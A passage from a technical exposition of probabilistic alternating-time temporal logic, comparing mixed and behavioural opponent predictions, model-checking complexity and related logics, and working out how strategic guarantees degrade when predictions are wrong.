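Bulling and Jamroga leave the success measure open, so the same definition can produce different logics. For example, each path can score 1 if it satisfies the goal and 0 if it does not. If success is the minimum score over all paths that $s_A$ allows, a success value of 1 means that the strategy works whatever the opponents do, which is the ATL guarantee. If success is the expected score under the prediction, the result is pATL. For "always channel 2", the minimum score is 0 and the expected score is 0.7.

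The maximum for the same strategy is 1, because agent 2 might pick channel 2. A logic based on the maximum would count a goal as achievable if at least one path satisfies it, no matter which agents must cooperate to produce that path. For the four basic goals, this is the "collaborative possibility" that made the original Gigamax specification too weak.

Werner (2025), in *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence*, draws a similar distinction between "pessimistic but safe" and "optimistic but unsafe" ability. His definitions are stricter than a simple maximum over paths, because the agent's strategy must bring about the goal in every possible outcome. The minimum or maximum applies only to the utility the agent gets from the goal. Even so, under the optimistic definition, an agent's ability can have a high value that depends entirely on luck or on help from others.

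Werner also defines an ability based on a prediction that assigns no probabilities to what others will do. The agent knows something about the others' plans, and its strategy must succeed in every future compatible with those plans. In his example, Henry can meet Sue at a chess match because he knows she intends to be there. Sue would stay away if she knew Henry was coming, so his ability depends on her ignorance. This is a worst-case guarantee over a restricted set of opponent behaviours.

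When success counts as one and failure as zero, the expected value treats all failures alike. A score of 0.7 could mean that three in ten messages arrive late or that three in ten attempts end in a crash. Werner points out that when outcomes have utilities, an unlikely but very bad outcome can outweigh likelier, less bad ones. In pATL, a designer who wants to distinguish between kinds of failure has to write a separate formula for each.

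### One draw or a fresh draw each time

Bulling and Jamroga define two kinds of prediction. A mixed prediction is a probability distribution σ over the opponents' pure memoryless strategies. The opponents draw one complete strategy at the start and follow it for the whole run. In their models the transitions are deterministic, so each pair of strategies $s_A$ and $t$ produces exactly one path $\lambda(s_A,t)$, and the score is

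$$\mathrm{success}(s_A,\sigma,q,\gamma)=\sum_{t}\sigma(t)\cdot \mathrm{holds}_\gamma(\lambda(s_A,t)),$$

where $\mathrm{holds}_\gamma$ is 1 if the path satisfies γ and 0 otherwise. In the channel game, "always channel 2" scores 0.3·0 + 0.7·1 = 0.7.

Under a behavioural prediction β, the opponents choose an action at random each time they reach a state, with probabilities that depend only on that state. The score is the probability that γ holds when the opponents follow β against $s_A$.

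The mixed and behavioural predictions give the same probability of success in a single round of the channel game, but different probabilities when agent 1 can resend a lost message. Suppose agent 1 always uses channel 2. Under the mixed prediction, agent 2's radio is permanently set to channel 1 with probability 0.3, in which case every attempt fails, so the message eventually gets through with probability 0.7. Under the behavioural prediction, each attempt fails independently with probability 0.3, so the message gets through within five attempts with probability $1-0.3^5$, or about 0.998, and eventually with probability 1.

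The statement "agent 2 picks channel 2 in seven rounds out of ten" fits both predictions. It supports the behavioural prediction if the figure comes from watching one radio switch back and forth, and the mixed prediction if it comes from a survey in which seven radios out of ten stayed on channel 2. An average over both rounds and devices can't distinguish the two predictions, although their scores for resending differ by 0.3.

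The mathematics looks simpler for mixed predictions than for behavioural ones. When all agents follow pure memoryless strategies in a deterministic model, the path starts repeating once it returns to an earlier state, so only finitely many paths can occur and the score is a finite sum. With a behavioural prediction, there may be uncountably many paths that each have probability 0. Bulling and Jamroga therefore assign probabilities to sets of paths that share a beginning, extend these to a probability measure and prove that every goal in the language has a well-defined probability.

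### Why the proponents need no coin

The proponents need only pure strategies against a behavioural prediction. If they randomise in some state, their probability of success from there is an average over the actions they might take, so it is never higher than the probability for the best action. They can therefore take that action instead. Memory does not help either, because the opponents' future behaviour depends only on the current state. This is a standard result about Markov decision processes, and for the four basic goals it gives a pure memoryless strategy that is best in every state.

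For teams, this removes the problem of shared coins. In the sliding-door example, suppose the adversary is predicted to open each side with probability 1/2 at every step. If both robots always push left, they never break the object and eventually get it through with probability 1. Against an arbitrary adversary, robots with separate coins can guarantee success with probability at most 1/3.

With mixed predictions, the proponents' chance of success depends on when they toss the coin. If they toss it once at the start to choose among pure strategies, their score is again an average of those strategies' scores, so it cannot exceed the best of them. But if agent 1 tosses a fair coin before every attempt to resend, it eventually matches agent 2 whichever channel agent 2 is stuck on, and so succeeds with probability 1, compared with 0.7 for the best pure memoryless strategy.

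Agent 1 can do equally well without randomising if it remembers whether an attempt has failed. It tries channel 2 first and channel 1 afterwards, so the message gets through by the second attempt. Proponents with memory therefore need no randomisation against mixed predictions either, but pATL allows them neither memory nor randomisation. A modeller can correct the resulting underestimate by adding a state that records the first failure, which lets a memoryless strategy switch channels and raises the score from 0.7 to 1.

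### Checking mixed predictions

Mixed predictions are difficult to write down and even harder to check. An opponent with two actions in each of 30 states has more than a billion pure memoryless strategies. Bulling and Jamroga assume that the modeller describes the distribution compactly, as a list of conditions with probabilities. Each strategy that meets condition $C_i$ has probability $p_i$, no strategy meets two conditions, and an algorithm can test each condition in polynomial time.

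Even then, checking is PP-hard. The class PP contains problems that amount to asking whether more than half of a huge number of candidates pass an easy test. A typical example is whether more than half of all assignments of "true" and "false" to the variables of a logical formula make the formula true. Bulling and Jamroga turn this question into a game:

1. The formula consists of clauses, each of which needs at least one true literal (a variable or its negation). The game has one state for each literal.
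2. In each of these states, the only agent declares the variable true or false. If this makes the literal true, the game moves to the next clause, and otherwise to the next literal in the same clause.
3. The agent wins after the last clause and loses if every literal in some clause fails.
4. The prediction gives equal probability to every strategy that declares each variable consistently, and probability 0 to all others.

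Each consistent strategy corresponds to one assignment, so the score, which is the probability of winning, equals the share of assignments that make the formula true. For the paper's example, $(x_1\vee\neg x_3\vee x_4)\wedge(x_1\vee x_2\vee x_3)$, 12 of the 16 assignments do, so the score is 0.75. The proof then checks whether the empty coalition has a score of at least 0.5. With $n$ variables, this threshold should be slightly higher, at $1/2+1/2^n$, because the original question was whether *more* than half of the assignments make the formula true.

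The coalition in this proof has no decisions to make, so all of the difficulty comes from working out what the prediction implies. Since PP contains both NP and co-NP, the problem is also hard for those classes.

For the upper bound, Bulling and Jamroga guess a strategy for A and then use a counting procedure to find how many opponent strategies meet each condition $C_i$ and lead to success. They multiply each count by $p_i$, add the results and compare the total with $p$. This takes only polynomial space, because a machine can check the opponents' strategies one at a time and keep only a running total. Their results place the problem between PP and PSPACE but leave its exact complexity open.

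Finding the best strategy for A remains NP-hard even if the modeller lists only a few opponent strategies, although scoring a given strategy is then easy because one only has to follow one path for each entry in the list. One can show the hardness with a game that has one state per variable, where the proponent chooses that variable's truth value. Each listed opponent strategy leads the game through the variables of one clause until a chosen value satisfies the clause. A memoryless proponent cannot adapt its choices to the clause being tested. If the listed strategies are equally likely, its score is therefore the share of satisfied clauses, and a score of 1 is possible exactly if the whole formula is satisfiable.

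### Checking behavioural predictions

Checking takes polynomial time when the predictions are behavioural. As in ATL, the algorithm evaluates the innermost formulas first. For each coalition operator, it builds a Markov decision process whose transition probabilities include the prediction, computes the highest probability of reaching the goal, and compares it with $p$.

This highest probability is the solution of a linear program. Baier, Brázdil and colleagues, in *Stochastic Game Logic*, describe the method for a very general class of goals. For "eventually φ", set $v(q)=1$ in every state where φ holds, and in every other state require

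$$v(q)\ \ge\ \sum_{q'}P(q'\mid q,a)\,v(q')\qquad\text{for every joint action } a \text{ of A}.$$

The smallest non-negative numbers that meet these conditions are the highest probabilities of success. Suppose agent 1 can resend messages, but its transmitter breaks down after one failed attempt in ten. While the transmitter works, using channel 2 gives the condition $v\ge 0.7+0.27v$ and using channel 1 gives $v\ge 0.3+0.63v$. The first condition is stricter, and its smallest solution is $0.7/0.73$, about 0.96.

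Bulling and Jamroga were surprised that success is easier to check against behavioural predictions than against mixed ones, even though the behavioural version uses more advanced mathematics. A behavioural prediction makes the opponents' choice in one state independent of their choices elsewhere, so the algorithm can summarise everything that might happen after a state in one number. Under a mixed prediction, what the opponents do in one state is evidence about what they will do in others, so the current state alone doesn't determine the chances of success.

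They also claim that the running time is proportional to $m\cdot\ell$, the number of transitions times the length of the formula, which would make pATL as fast to check as ATL. Their argument does not quite establish this. It computes the highest probability with an existing algorithm that they describe only as polynomial in $m$, and linear programming has no known linear-time algorithm. The weaker claim of polynomial time is enough for their main result, that the problem is P-complete.

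P-complete problems are the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, and computer scientists do not expect parallel computers to speed them up dramatically. The proof of hardness uses graphs in which the proponent chooses at nodes that need one successful successor, and the opponent chooses at nodes that need all their successors to succeed. If the graph has no cycles and the prediction gives every opponent action a positive probability, the proponent can succeed with probability 1 exactly when it has the ATL guarantee, so checking pATL solves the graph problem.

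### Other ways to fix what the opponents do

Several other logics let a formula restrict the opponents' strategy. They differ in whether one formula can combine such a restriction with a guarantee against every opponent. If a designer writes an ATL or PATL formula alongside a pATL formula, a different strategy can satisfy each one. A deployed system runs one strategy, so a designer who wants both guarantees needs one formula that requires the same strategy to meet both.

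**Counterfactual ATL.** *A Logic for Strategic Reasoning* (van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge, 2005) extends ATL with formulas $C_i(\sigma,\varphi)$, which mean "if agent $i$ committed to strategy σ, then φ would hold". It evaluates such a formula by deleting every transition in which agent $i$ departs from σ and checking φ in the remaining model.

In an example for the logic CATL, three agents control a rocket that can carry cargo from London to Paris. Agents 2 and 3 cannot guarantee delivery, because only agent 3 of the two can load the cargo and agent 1 can cancel each attempt by unloading at the same moment. If agent 1 commits to doing nothing, agents 2 and 3 can deliver the cargo. CATL has no probabilities, so it can only express a prediction that the opponent will certainly follow one particular strategy. Model checking CATL takes polynomial time.

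Commitment in CATL is irrevocable. Once the transitions are removed, formulas inside the scope of the commitment can no longer describe what agent $i$ could have done instead. The proponents can also commit, so a formula can fix A's strategy, require one goal against every opponent, and then add a commitment by the opponents and require a second goal. But the formula has to name A's strategy. It cannot require that a suitable one exists without listing all the candidates.

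**Markov Temporal Logic.** Jamroga (2008), in *A Temporal Logic for Multi-Agent MDP's*, brings together named strategies, chance and numerical rewards. A formula in this logic has a numerical value. The operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ gives the highest value that A can secure against the most harmful response, and $(\mathrm{str}_B\,\xi)$ fixes the strategy of B to ξ, which may be randomised. Jamroga suggests that ξ could come from learning, statistical analysis or assumptions about rationality. Bulling and Jamroga note that one can translate pATL with behavioural predictions into this logic. With M for the expected value over paths and ≼ for "is at most", the translation of their formula is

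$$p\preccurlyeq(\mathrm{str}_B\,\omega)\,\langle\langle A\rangle\rangle\, \mathrm{M}\gamma.$$

Jamroga compares three specifications on a small model with two agents. Agent 1 can secure an expected reward of 0.6 against an adversary, 0.68 if agent 2 acts at random, and 0.9 if agent 2 cooperates. Agent 1's best action is the same in the first two cases and different in the third, so predicting random behavior instead of assuming an adversary raises the expected reward without changing what agent 1 should do.

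A second example concerns robots that rescue people from a burning house. The designer can treat the people as adversaries, include some of them in the team, or assume that they move at random. Jamroga considers a uniform distribution over their actions more realistic than the worst case. But that distribution is still a substantive assumption about behavior, since people in a fire tend to head for exits they know. Numerical values also allow one formula to combine the expected share of people saved with a small weight for keeping the robots intact.

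Nested operators need care in such logics. In a later version, presented in Jamroga's *A Temporal Logic for Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems*, each nested strategic operator discards the strategies fixed before it, as in ATL. That version has no operator for predictions, but if a designer added one under the same rule, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ would discard the prediction before evaluating A's ability against it.

**Stochastic Game Logic (SGL).** Baier and colleagues take the opposite approach for turn-based games with chance. In SGL, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ selects a strategy that stays in force for the rest of the formula unless a later operator replaces it. The probability operator then covers all strategies of the agents whose strategies are not yet fixed. They illustrate the need for replacement with a banker who wants a 90% chance of earning over $100,000 within a year, but must also be able to switch at any time to a plan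 that makes $120,000 available the next day.

SGL has no names for particular strategies, but a formula can describe one through its probabilities. Let B contain all agents outside A, and let ‖B‖ mean "for every strategy of B". Then one can write

$$\langle\langle A\rangle\rangle\big(P_{\ge c}(\psi)\ \wedge\ \|B\|\,(\mathit{pred}\rightarrow P_{\ge d}(\psi))\big).$$

The first part requires probability $c$ against every opponent. In the second part, *pred* is the condition that whenever B moves, the next state has the predicted probabilities. This condition can be expressed if labels identify the states. A single strategy for A must satisfy both parts. SGL does not cover the channel game itself, because the agents in that game choose simultaneously.

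**Probabilistic Strategy Logic.** Aminof, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Strategy Logic*, allow simultaneous choices and use variables for strategies. If $x$ stands for A's strategy, $y$ for any strategy of the opponents and $w$ for the predicted one, both guarantees fit into a short formula:

$$\exists x\,\big(\forall y\ P_{x,y}(\psi)\ge c\ \ \wedge\ \ P_{x,w}(\psi)\ge d\big).$$

The logic, called PSL, has no built-in constants such as $w$, but they are easy to add. For memoryless strategies, Aminof and colleagues translate each formula into a statement about real numbers, with one number for the probability of each action in each state. To add a known prediction, we insert its probabilities into this statement. Aminof and colleagues use similar constraints to require pure strategies or to make an agent act the same way in states it cannot distinguish.

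PSL can also compare two probabilities, while SGL can only compare a probability with a constant. A designer could therefore require that the probability of success against any opponent be at most 0.1 lower than against the predicted opponent. Comparing probabilities also lets PSL describe opponents who play a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.

The more expressive logics are much more expensive to check:

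| Logic | Can one strategy of A have to meet both guarantees? | Cost of model checking |
|---|---|---|
| pATL | no | polynomial time for behavioural predictions, between PP and PSPACE for mixed ones |
| CATL | yes, if the formula names the strategy, but without probabilities | polynomial time |
| Markov Temporal Logic (2008) | yes, if the formula names the strategy | Jamroga gives no bound |
| SGL | yes, in turn-based games | PSPACE-complete for pure memoryless strategies, PSPACE-hard and in exponential space for randomised memoryless ones, undecidable with memory |
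| PSL | yes | exponential space for memoryless strategies and simple goals without deep nesting, undecidable with memory |

For SGL with randomised memoryless strategies, Aminof and colleagues give a bound of doubly exponential space, which is higher than the bound Baier and colleagues give. For PSL with arbitrary combinations of goals, Aminof and colleagues give a bound that is exponential in the size of the system and triply exponential in the length of the formula.

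The restriction to memoryless strategies also changes what the formulas mean. PSL with unrestricted strategies contains PATL, but the memoryless version, which is the one an algorithm can check, sometimes disagrees with PATL. For example, the opponent in "hide or run" needs unlimited memory to keep a positive chance of holding the runner back forever, so the memoryless version gives the opposite answer.

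Most of this computational complexity comes from searching for a strategy. If the designer already has a memoryless controller for A, both guarantees can be checked in polynomial time. Fixing the controller leaves a Markov decision process in which the opponents minimise the probability of success, and adding a behavioural prediction leaves a Markov chain.

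## When does success against a predicted opponent hold against the opponents actually met?

A pATL score depends on the prediction, and the opponents a system meets may behave differently. Sometimes this does no harm, because a score of 1 already implies the worst-case guarantee. In other cases, the loss depends on how large the error is, how long the system runs, and whether the error changes the prediction's support, meaning the set of actions or strategies with probability above zero. (Errors that arise because the opponents react to the system are a separate problem.)

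### When a score of 1 covers every opponent

Bulling and Jamroga prove an exact result for mixed predictions, in which the opponents draw one complete strategy at the start. Their Theorem 1 applies if the prediction ω gives every pure memoryless opponent strategy a positive probability and the goal γ contains no further coalition operators. Then, in every finite model and every state $q$,

$$q\models_{\mathrm{ATL}}\langle\langle A\rangle\rangle\gamma\quad\text{iff}\quad q\models_{\mathrm{pATL}}\langle\langle A\rangle\rangle^{1}_{\omega}\gamma.$$

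A strategy that succeeds on every path succeeds against every response, so it scores 1. Conversely, a strategy that scores 1 must beat every response. The score is the total probability of the responses that the strategy beats. All responses have positive probability and the probabilities add up to 1, so even one failure would leave the score below 1.

The proof needs one more step. ATL requires success on every path, and an opponent who acts differently on different visits to the same state can produce paths that no memoryless response produces. Bulling and Jamroga's proof takes for granted that some memoryless response produces any given failing path, which isn't always true. But the theorem only needs a weaker fact: if any path fails, some memoryless response also produces a failing path, perhaps a different one. Once A has chosen its strategy, the opponents are choosing a route through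 a finite graph, and the fact holds for each of ATL's goals:

- For "next φ", only the first step matters.
- For "always φ", the opponents have to reach a state where φ is false. The shortest route there visits no state twice, so a memoryless response can follow it.
- For "φ until ψ", the opponents can take a shortest route to a state where both are false, without passing through ψ. Or they can avoid ψ forever. A path that does this in a finite graph must return to some state, and from then on the opponents can repeat the same loop with one action per state.

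The equivalence can fail for richer goals. Suppose an opponent in a hallway can enter the left or right room and must then return to the hallway. The goal is that it never visits both rooms. A memoryless opponent always enters the same room, so the score is 1 under every mixed prediction, but an opponent that alternates between rooms defeats the goal. ATL* can express this goal with a single coalition operator, but ATL cannot.

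A uniform distribution over the opponents' strategies satisfies the condition of Theorem 1 in every finite model. Bulling and Jamroga conclude that one can translate any ATL formula into pATL by giving each coalition operator this prediction and the threshold 1. Checking pATL with mixed predictions is PP-hard in general, but the theorem allows the polynomial-time ATL algorithm to be used when the predictions have full support and the threshold is 1.

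None of this extends to thresholds just below 1. Suppose a lock has 30 stages with two buttons at each, and a wrong button sets off an alarm and ends the attempt. The owner wants the lock never to open. Only one of the intruder's $2^{30}$ memoryless strategies opens it, so the uniform prediction gives a score above 0.999999999. Yet the owner has no ATL guarantee, and an intruder who knows the code gets in every time. A model checker that rounds its results could easily return 1 here.

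### The waiting example

Behavioural predictions, under which the opponents make a new choice at every step, do not have an equally simple equivalence. Bulling and Jamroga show this with a two-state model in which agent 1 wants to get from state $q_1$ to state $q_2$. Agent 1 has only one action, and at each step the opponent either lets it through or makes it wait. Agent 1 has no ATL guarantee of reaching $q_2$, because the opponent might make it wait forever.

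Suppose the opponent makes agent 1 wait with probability $e < 1$ at each step, independently of earlier steps. Agent 1 gets through within $n$ steps with probability $1-e^n$, which approaches 1 as $n$ grows. It therefore eventually gets through with probability 1, and the only path on which it fails, waiting forever, has probability 0.

| Probability $e$ of waiting | Success within 100 steps | Eventual success |
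|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99997 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.095 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows differ by only 0.001 in the opponent's behaviour at each step, but by 1 in the probability of eventual success. Under an "eventually" specification, the first three rows are also equally good, although agent 1 waits 10 steps on average in the first and 1,000 in the third.

Bulling and Jamroga state in Proposition 3 that in some model there is no ATL guarantee although the pATL score is 1 "for every behavioral strategy". Their example supports this only for predictions that give both of the opponent's actions positive probability, since the score is 0 at $e=1$. The proposition is still true as stated, because the channel game with resending is such a model. Whatever fixed probabilities agent 2 uses, agent 1 can always pick the more likely channel. Each attempt then succeeds with probability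 at least 1/2, so the message eventually gets through with probability 1. But agent 1 has no ATL guarantee, because agent 2 might pick the other channel every time.

The disagreement with ATL affects only goals that require something to happen eventually. If the opponents can violate a goal in finitely many steps, and the prediction gives all their actions positive probability, then that violation also has positive probability and the score is below 1. So for "next" and "always" goals, a score of 1 implies the ATL guarantee even in models with cycles. For "eventually" and "until" goals, a score of 1 rules out every violation except endless postponement, which can have probability 0.

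By Proposition 4, the equivalence with ATL used in the hardness proof for behavioural predictions holds again in models whose only cycles are final states that lead only back to themselves. Such a model has finitely many paths, so under full support each path that A's strategy allows has positive probability. Adding a deadline has the same effect, because a state that records the time cannot recur before the deadline. In the waiting example, the score for "within 100 steps" is below 1 for every positive $e$, which correctly shows there is no worst-case guarantee.

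When there are cycles and no deadline, a score of 1 for "eventually φ" under full support amounts to an ATL guarantee with a strong fairness constraint, like the one for the railway controller. The constraint requires the opponents to take each available joint action infinitely often in any state they visit infinitely often. The sizes of the predicted probabilities don't affect whether the score is 1.

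Giving every opponent action at least a small probability is cautious for harmful actions, since including them can only reveal risks, but optimistic for helpful actions that the opponent may never take. In the waiting example, predicting that the opponent will let agent 1 through with probability 0.001 raises the score for eventual success from 0 to 1.

### How errors add up before a deadline

When there is a deadline, we can bound the damage from a wrong prediction. The usual measure of the error is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of actions. If agent 2 picks channel 2 with probability 0.6 instead of the predicted 0.7, the total variation is 0.1.

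Let δ now denote the size of the prediction error instead of the transition function. Suppose that after every history, the opponents' true distribution over joint actions is within δ of the prediction. Suppose also that the proponents keep their strategy and the first $H$ steps determine whether they meet the goal. To find how much the probability of success can change, imagine two runs side by side, one with the predicted opponents and one with the real ones.

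The argument uses a standard fact, which *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) includes among its mathematical tools. Given two distributions, one can draw a pair of values, one from each, so that the two values differ with probability exactly equal to the total variation. The derivation then goes as follows:

1. Both runs start in the same state. Draw the opponents' actions for the two runs as such a pair, so that they agree with probability at least $1-\delta$.
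2. Use the same random draws in both runs for the proponents' actions and for chance in the environment. If the opponents' actions agree, both runs then move to the same state.
3. Repeat this for as long as the runs stay together. After $H$ steps, they are still identical with probability at least $(1-\delta)^H$.
4. Identical runs either both meet the goal or both miss it, so the probabilities of success can differ by at most the probability that the runs have separated.

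This gives

$$\big|P_{\text{predicted}}(\gamma)-P_{\text{true}}(\gamma)\big|\ \le\ 1-(1-\delta)^H\ \le\ H\delta.$$

For δ = 0.001 and $H$ = 100, the bound is about 0.095, so a guaranteed success probability of 0.95 may fall to about 0.855. To keep the loss below 0.01 over 100 steps, the prediction would have to be accurate to within about 0.0001 at each step.

No bound smaller than $1-(1-\delta)^H$ holds for all models. Suppose the opponent is predicted to complete the goal with probability δ at each step and otherwise do nothing. If the real opponent never completes the goal and instead ruins it with probability δ at each step, the probability of success falls by exactly this amount.

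The simpler bound $H\delta$ is nearly as tight as the exact formula for small errors but useless for larger ones. With δ = 0.01 and $H$ = 100, it allows a loss of 1, while the exact formula allows 0.63. Reinforcement learning has a similar result, the simulation lemma, which bounds the error in estimated values when a learner has only approximate transition probabilities and rewards. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) shows that the usual proofs overestimate how much errors in the transition probabilities compound, and derives a tight bound that grows less than linearly with those errors.

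Errors about several opponents add up too. If the opponents act independently, the total variation distance between their predicted and actual joint behaviour is at most the sum of the individual distances. With ten opponents and an error of 0.001 per step for each, a guaranteed success probability of 0.95 over 100 steps may fall to about 0.32. If the opponents don't act independently, accurate predictions for each of them are not enough. For example, two opponents who each pick one of two channels with probability 1/2 may choose separately or always pick the same one. The individual predictions are correct in both cases, but the total variation distance between the two joint distributions is 1/2.

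Errors in mixed predictions do not compound in this way. The opponents draw their strategies only once, so if the true distribution over their complete strategies is within δ of the prediction, any score changes by at most δ, however long the run. If an opponent makes agent 1 wait forever with probability 0.02 instead of the predicted 0.01, and otherwise lets it through at once, the probability of eventual success falls only from 0.99 to 0.98. However, δ measures the error over complete strategies, which may be large even if the error in each state is small. The result also assumes that the real opponents commit to one memoryless strategy for the whole run.

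### Errors without a deadline

As $H$ grows, the bound for behavioural predictions approaches 1 and no longer excludes anything. One can do better if the error leaves the support unchanged. Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, studies pairs of games with the same states and actions but slightly different transition probabilities. Two games are structurally equivalent if exactly the same transitions are possible in both. If $d$ is the largest difference between corresponding transition probabilities, η is the smallest positive transition probability in one of the games, and $|S|$ is the number of states, then the values of the two games differ by at most

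$$\Big(1+\frac{d}{\eta}\Big)^{2|S|}-1.$$

The bound does not depend on time, and the difference goes to 0 as $d$ goes to 0. The bound holds for a broad class of goals, including ATL's four. Chatterjee proves it first for Markov chains, then extends it to Markov decision processes and concurrent games.

The Markov chain version applies when the proponents use a memoryless strategy against a behavioural prediction and the real opponents also have some fixed memoryless behaviour. An error of at most δ in the predicted behaviour changes each transition probability by at most δ. If the real opponents use the same set of actions as predicted in each state, the same transitions remain possible.

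Chatterjee uses a random walk to show that the bound grows at the right rate for small errors. A token starts in the middle of a line of 101 positions, and an opponent moves it one place left or right at each step until it reaches an end. If both directions are equally likely, the token ends up on the left with probability 0.5. If the opponent moves left with probability 0.501, this rises to about 0.55. Chatterjee's bound allows a change of up to 0.50, which is about ten times the actual change. When the error is small, however, the bound and the actual change both grow in proportion to the number of states. With equal probabilities the walk takes 2,500 steps on average, and over that many steps the horizon bound would allow a change of 0.92.

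The formula's numerical bound is of little use for large models. With a million states and a smallest transition probability of 0.001, an engineer would need $d$ below about $5\cdot10^{-12}$ to guarantee a change below 0.01. The formula is mainly useful for showing that a small enough error has only a small effect if the support stays the same.

The same is true of strategies in turn-based games. Chatterjee shows that a pure memoryless strategy optimal for one set of probabilities stays nearly optimal in all structurally equivalent games with close enough probabilities. This result covers the decision process in which proponents face a behavioural prediction, so the strategy a pATL checker finds is still a reasonable choice if the predicted probabilities are slightly wrong but the structure is the same.

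If the support changes, none of this holds. Chatterjee's counterexample is essentially the waiting example, in which any fixed positive chance of getting through, however small, raises the probability of eventual success from 0 to 1.

Chatterjee argues that structural equivalence is often realistic, because engineers typically know which variables can change at each step and need to estimate only the probabilities. This argument is convincing for machinery, but less so for opponents. A model can list everything an opponent is able to do, but specifying the support of a prediction also requires assuming which of those things the opponent will sometimes do. For example, an opponent who could let agent 1 through at any step may never intend to.

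Even if the opponent lets agent 1 through with positive probability at every step, agent 1 may wait forever if that probability shrinks over time. For example, if the probability is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, agent 1 waits forever with probability 1/2. A behavioural prediction excludes such a decline by assumption, but a positive lower limit on the probability is enough. If the opponent lets agent 1 through with probability at least $c>0$ at every step, whatever has happened before, agent 1 succeeds within $n$ steps with probability at least $1-(1-c)^n$. This assumption is much weaker than an exact prediction, and the conclusion holds for every opponent that satisfies it.

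### Guarantees over a set of predictions

The lower limit $c$ describes a whole set of opponent behaviours. More generally, a specification can replace the single prediction with a set $U$ and require one strategy that works for all of it:

$$\exists\sigma_A\ \ \forall\beta\in U:\ P_q^{\sigma_A,\beta}(\gamma)\ge p.$$

This is a predicted-opponent guarantee if $U$ contains one prediction, and a worst-case guarantee if $U$ contains all possible behaviour. Between these extremes, the designer can choose how large an error the system has to tolerate.

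In the channel example, let $U$ contain every distribution within total variation δ of the original prediction, so that agent 2 picks channel 2 with a probability between $0.7-\delta$ and $0.7+\delta$ (or 1, if that is smaller):

| Radius δ | Always channel 2 | Fair coin | Best guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
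| 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No other mixture does better. If agent 1 picks channel 2 with probability $x\ge 1/2$, its guarantee is $x(0.7-\delta)+(1-x)(0.3+\delta)$. This increases with $x$ when δ is below 0.2 and decreases with $x$ when δ is above 0.2, so the best choice switches directly from "always channel 2" to the fair coin. Above 0.2, the prediction no longer helps, and agent 1 gets only its worst-case value. The table also shows that pATL's restriction to pure strategies, which doesn't lower the guarantee against a single behavioural prediction, can lower it against a set of them.

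For goals that take many steps, value iteration needs only a small change. Let $U(q)$ be the set of distributions that the opponents may use in state $q$, and let $P(q'\mid q,a,b)$ be the transition probabilities of the model. The update becomes

$$v_{n+1}(q)=\max_x\ \min_{\beta\in U(q)}\ \sum_a x(a)\sum_b\beta(b)\sum_{q'}P(q'\mid q,a,b)\,v_n(q').$$

This is the update for PATL with the opponents confined to $U(q)$. When the proponents use a pure action, the minimum over a set of radius δ is easy to find: the opponents shift probability δ from the action that is best for the proponents to the one that is worst. (If the best action has less probability than that, they take the rest from the next best.)

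In the waiting example, suppose the prediction is $e=0.99$ and the radius is 0.005. The worst case in the set is $e=0.995$, so agent 1 gets through eventually with probability 1, and within 100 steps with probability 0.39. The general horizon bound guarantees only 0.24 for those 100 steps. With a radius of 0.01, the set includes $e=1$, and both guaranteed probabilities fall to 0.

### Robust decision processes and who sees what

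These calculations are a form of robust Markov decision process, which He and Parker (2026), in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, describe as a decision problem with a set of possible next-state distributions for each state and action. The decision-maker looks for the strategy with the best worst-case result, as if an extra player, "nature", picked distributions from these sets to make the strategy fail. When nature stands for an opponent whose behaviour the designer may have mispredicted, the rules for nature's choices must match what that opponent can do.

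One such rule sets whether nature picks a distribution once and keeps it, or picks again on each visit to a state. Repeated choice is the safer assumption because it covers opponents whose behaviour drifts within the set. For "eventually" goals without a deadline, the assumption may not matter. Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, cite a result that both versions give the same answer when the sets are intervals of transition probabilities.

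The set should also depend on the state alone, as in the update above, because a simultaneous opponent does not see the proponents' action before choosing. In He and Parker, nature chooses separately for each state and joint action, which is natural when the uncertainty is about physical chance. In the channel example with a radius of 0.1, if nature can respond to agent 1's pick, it can lower the chance of a match to 0.6 when agent 1 picks channel 2 and to 0.2 when it picks channel 1. A fair coin then guarantees only 0.4, although it guarantees 0.5 against a real opponent who cannot see the pick. The lower figure is safe, but it understates the benefit of randomising.

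### Robustness to what other players do

In *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025) model players who each prepare for the worst distribution of the others' behaviour within a given distance of what they expect. Their example is an autonomous vehicle approaching a family waiting to cross the road. The vehicle can maintain its speed, decelerate or stop, and the family can wait or cross.

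In one Nash equilibrium, the vehicle maintains its speed and the family waits. This is the best equilibrium for the vehicle, but if the family crosses, the payoffs are −50 for the vehicle and −100 for the family. If both play their worst-case strategies, the vehicle stops and the family waits, so nobody moves. The sensible outcome, in which the vehicle slows down and the family waits, is neither a Nash equilibrium nor a pair of worst-case strategies, but it is a solution when each player guards against being moderately wrong about the other.

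Lanzetti and colleagues measure errors by optimal transport, the least weighted amount of probability that must move between actions to turn one distribution into another. With two actions, this is the same as total variation. With more actions, the designer can give some moves less weight, so that braking slightly late counts as a smaller deviation than not braking at all. The sets can include actions to which the prediction gives zero probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common alternative, does not allow this, so they reject it. Their sets also contain correlated deviations by several players, which would cover the two opponents who secretly coordinate their channels.

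To find a robust response, they replace the set with a price. An imaginary adversary may change the others' actions but has to pay λ for each unit of distance, and the player chooses its own strategy together with the λ that gives the highest guarantee. For "always channel 2" in the channel example, this guarantee is the maximum over λ ≥ 0 of

$$-\lambda\delta+0.7\cdot\min(1,\lambda).$$

For δ below 0.7, the maximum is at λ = 1, which gives the $0.7-\delta$ from the table. In finite games, the whole problem is a linear program.

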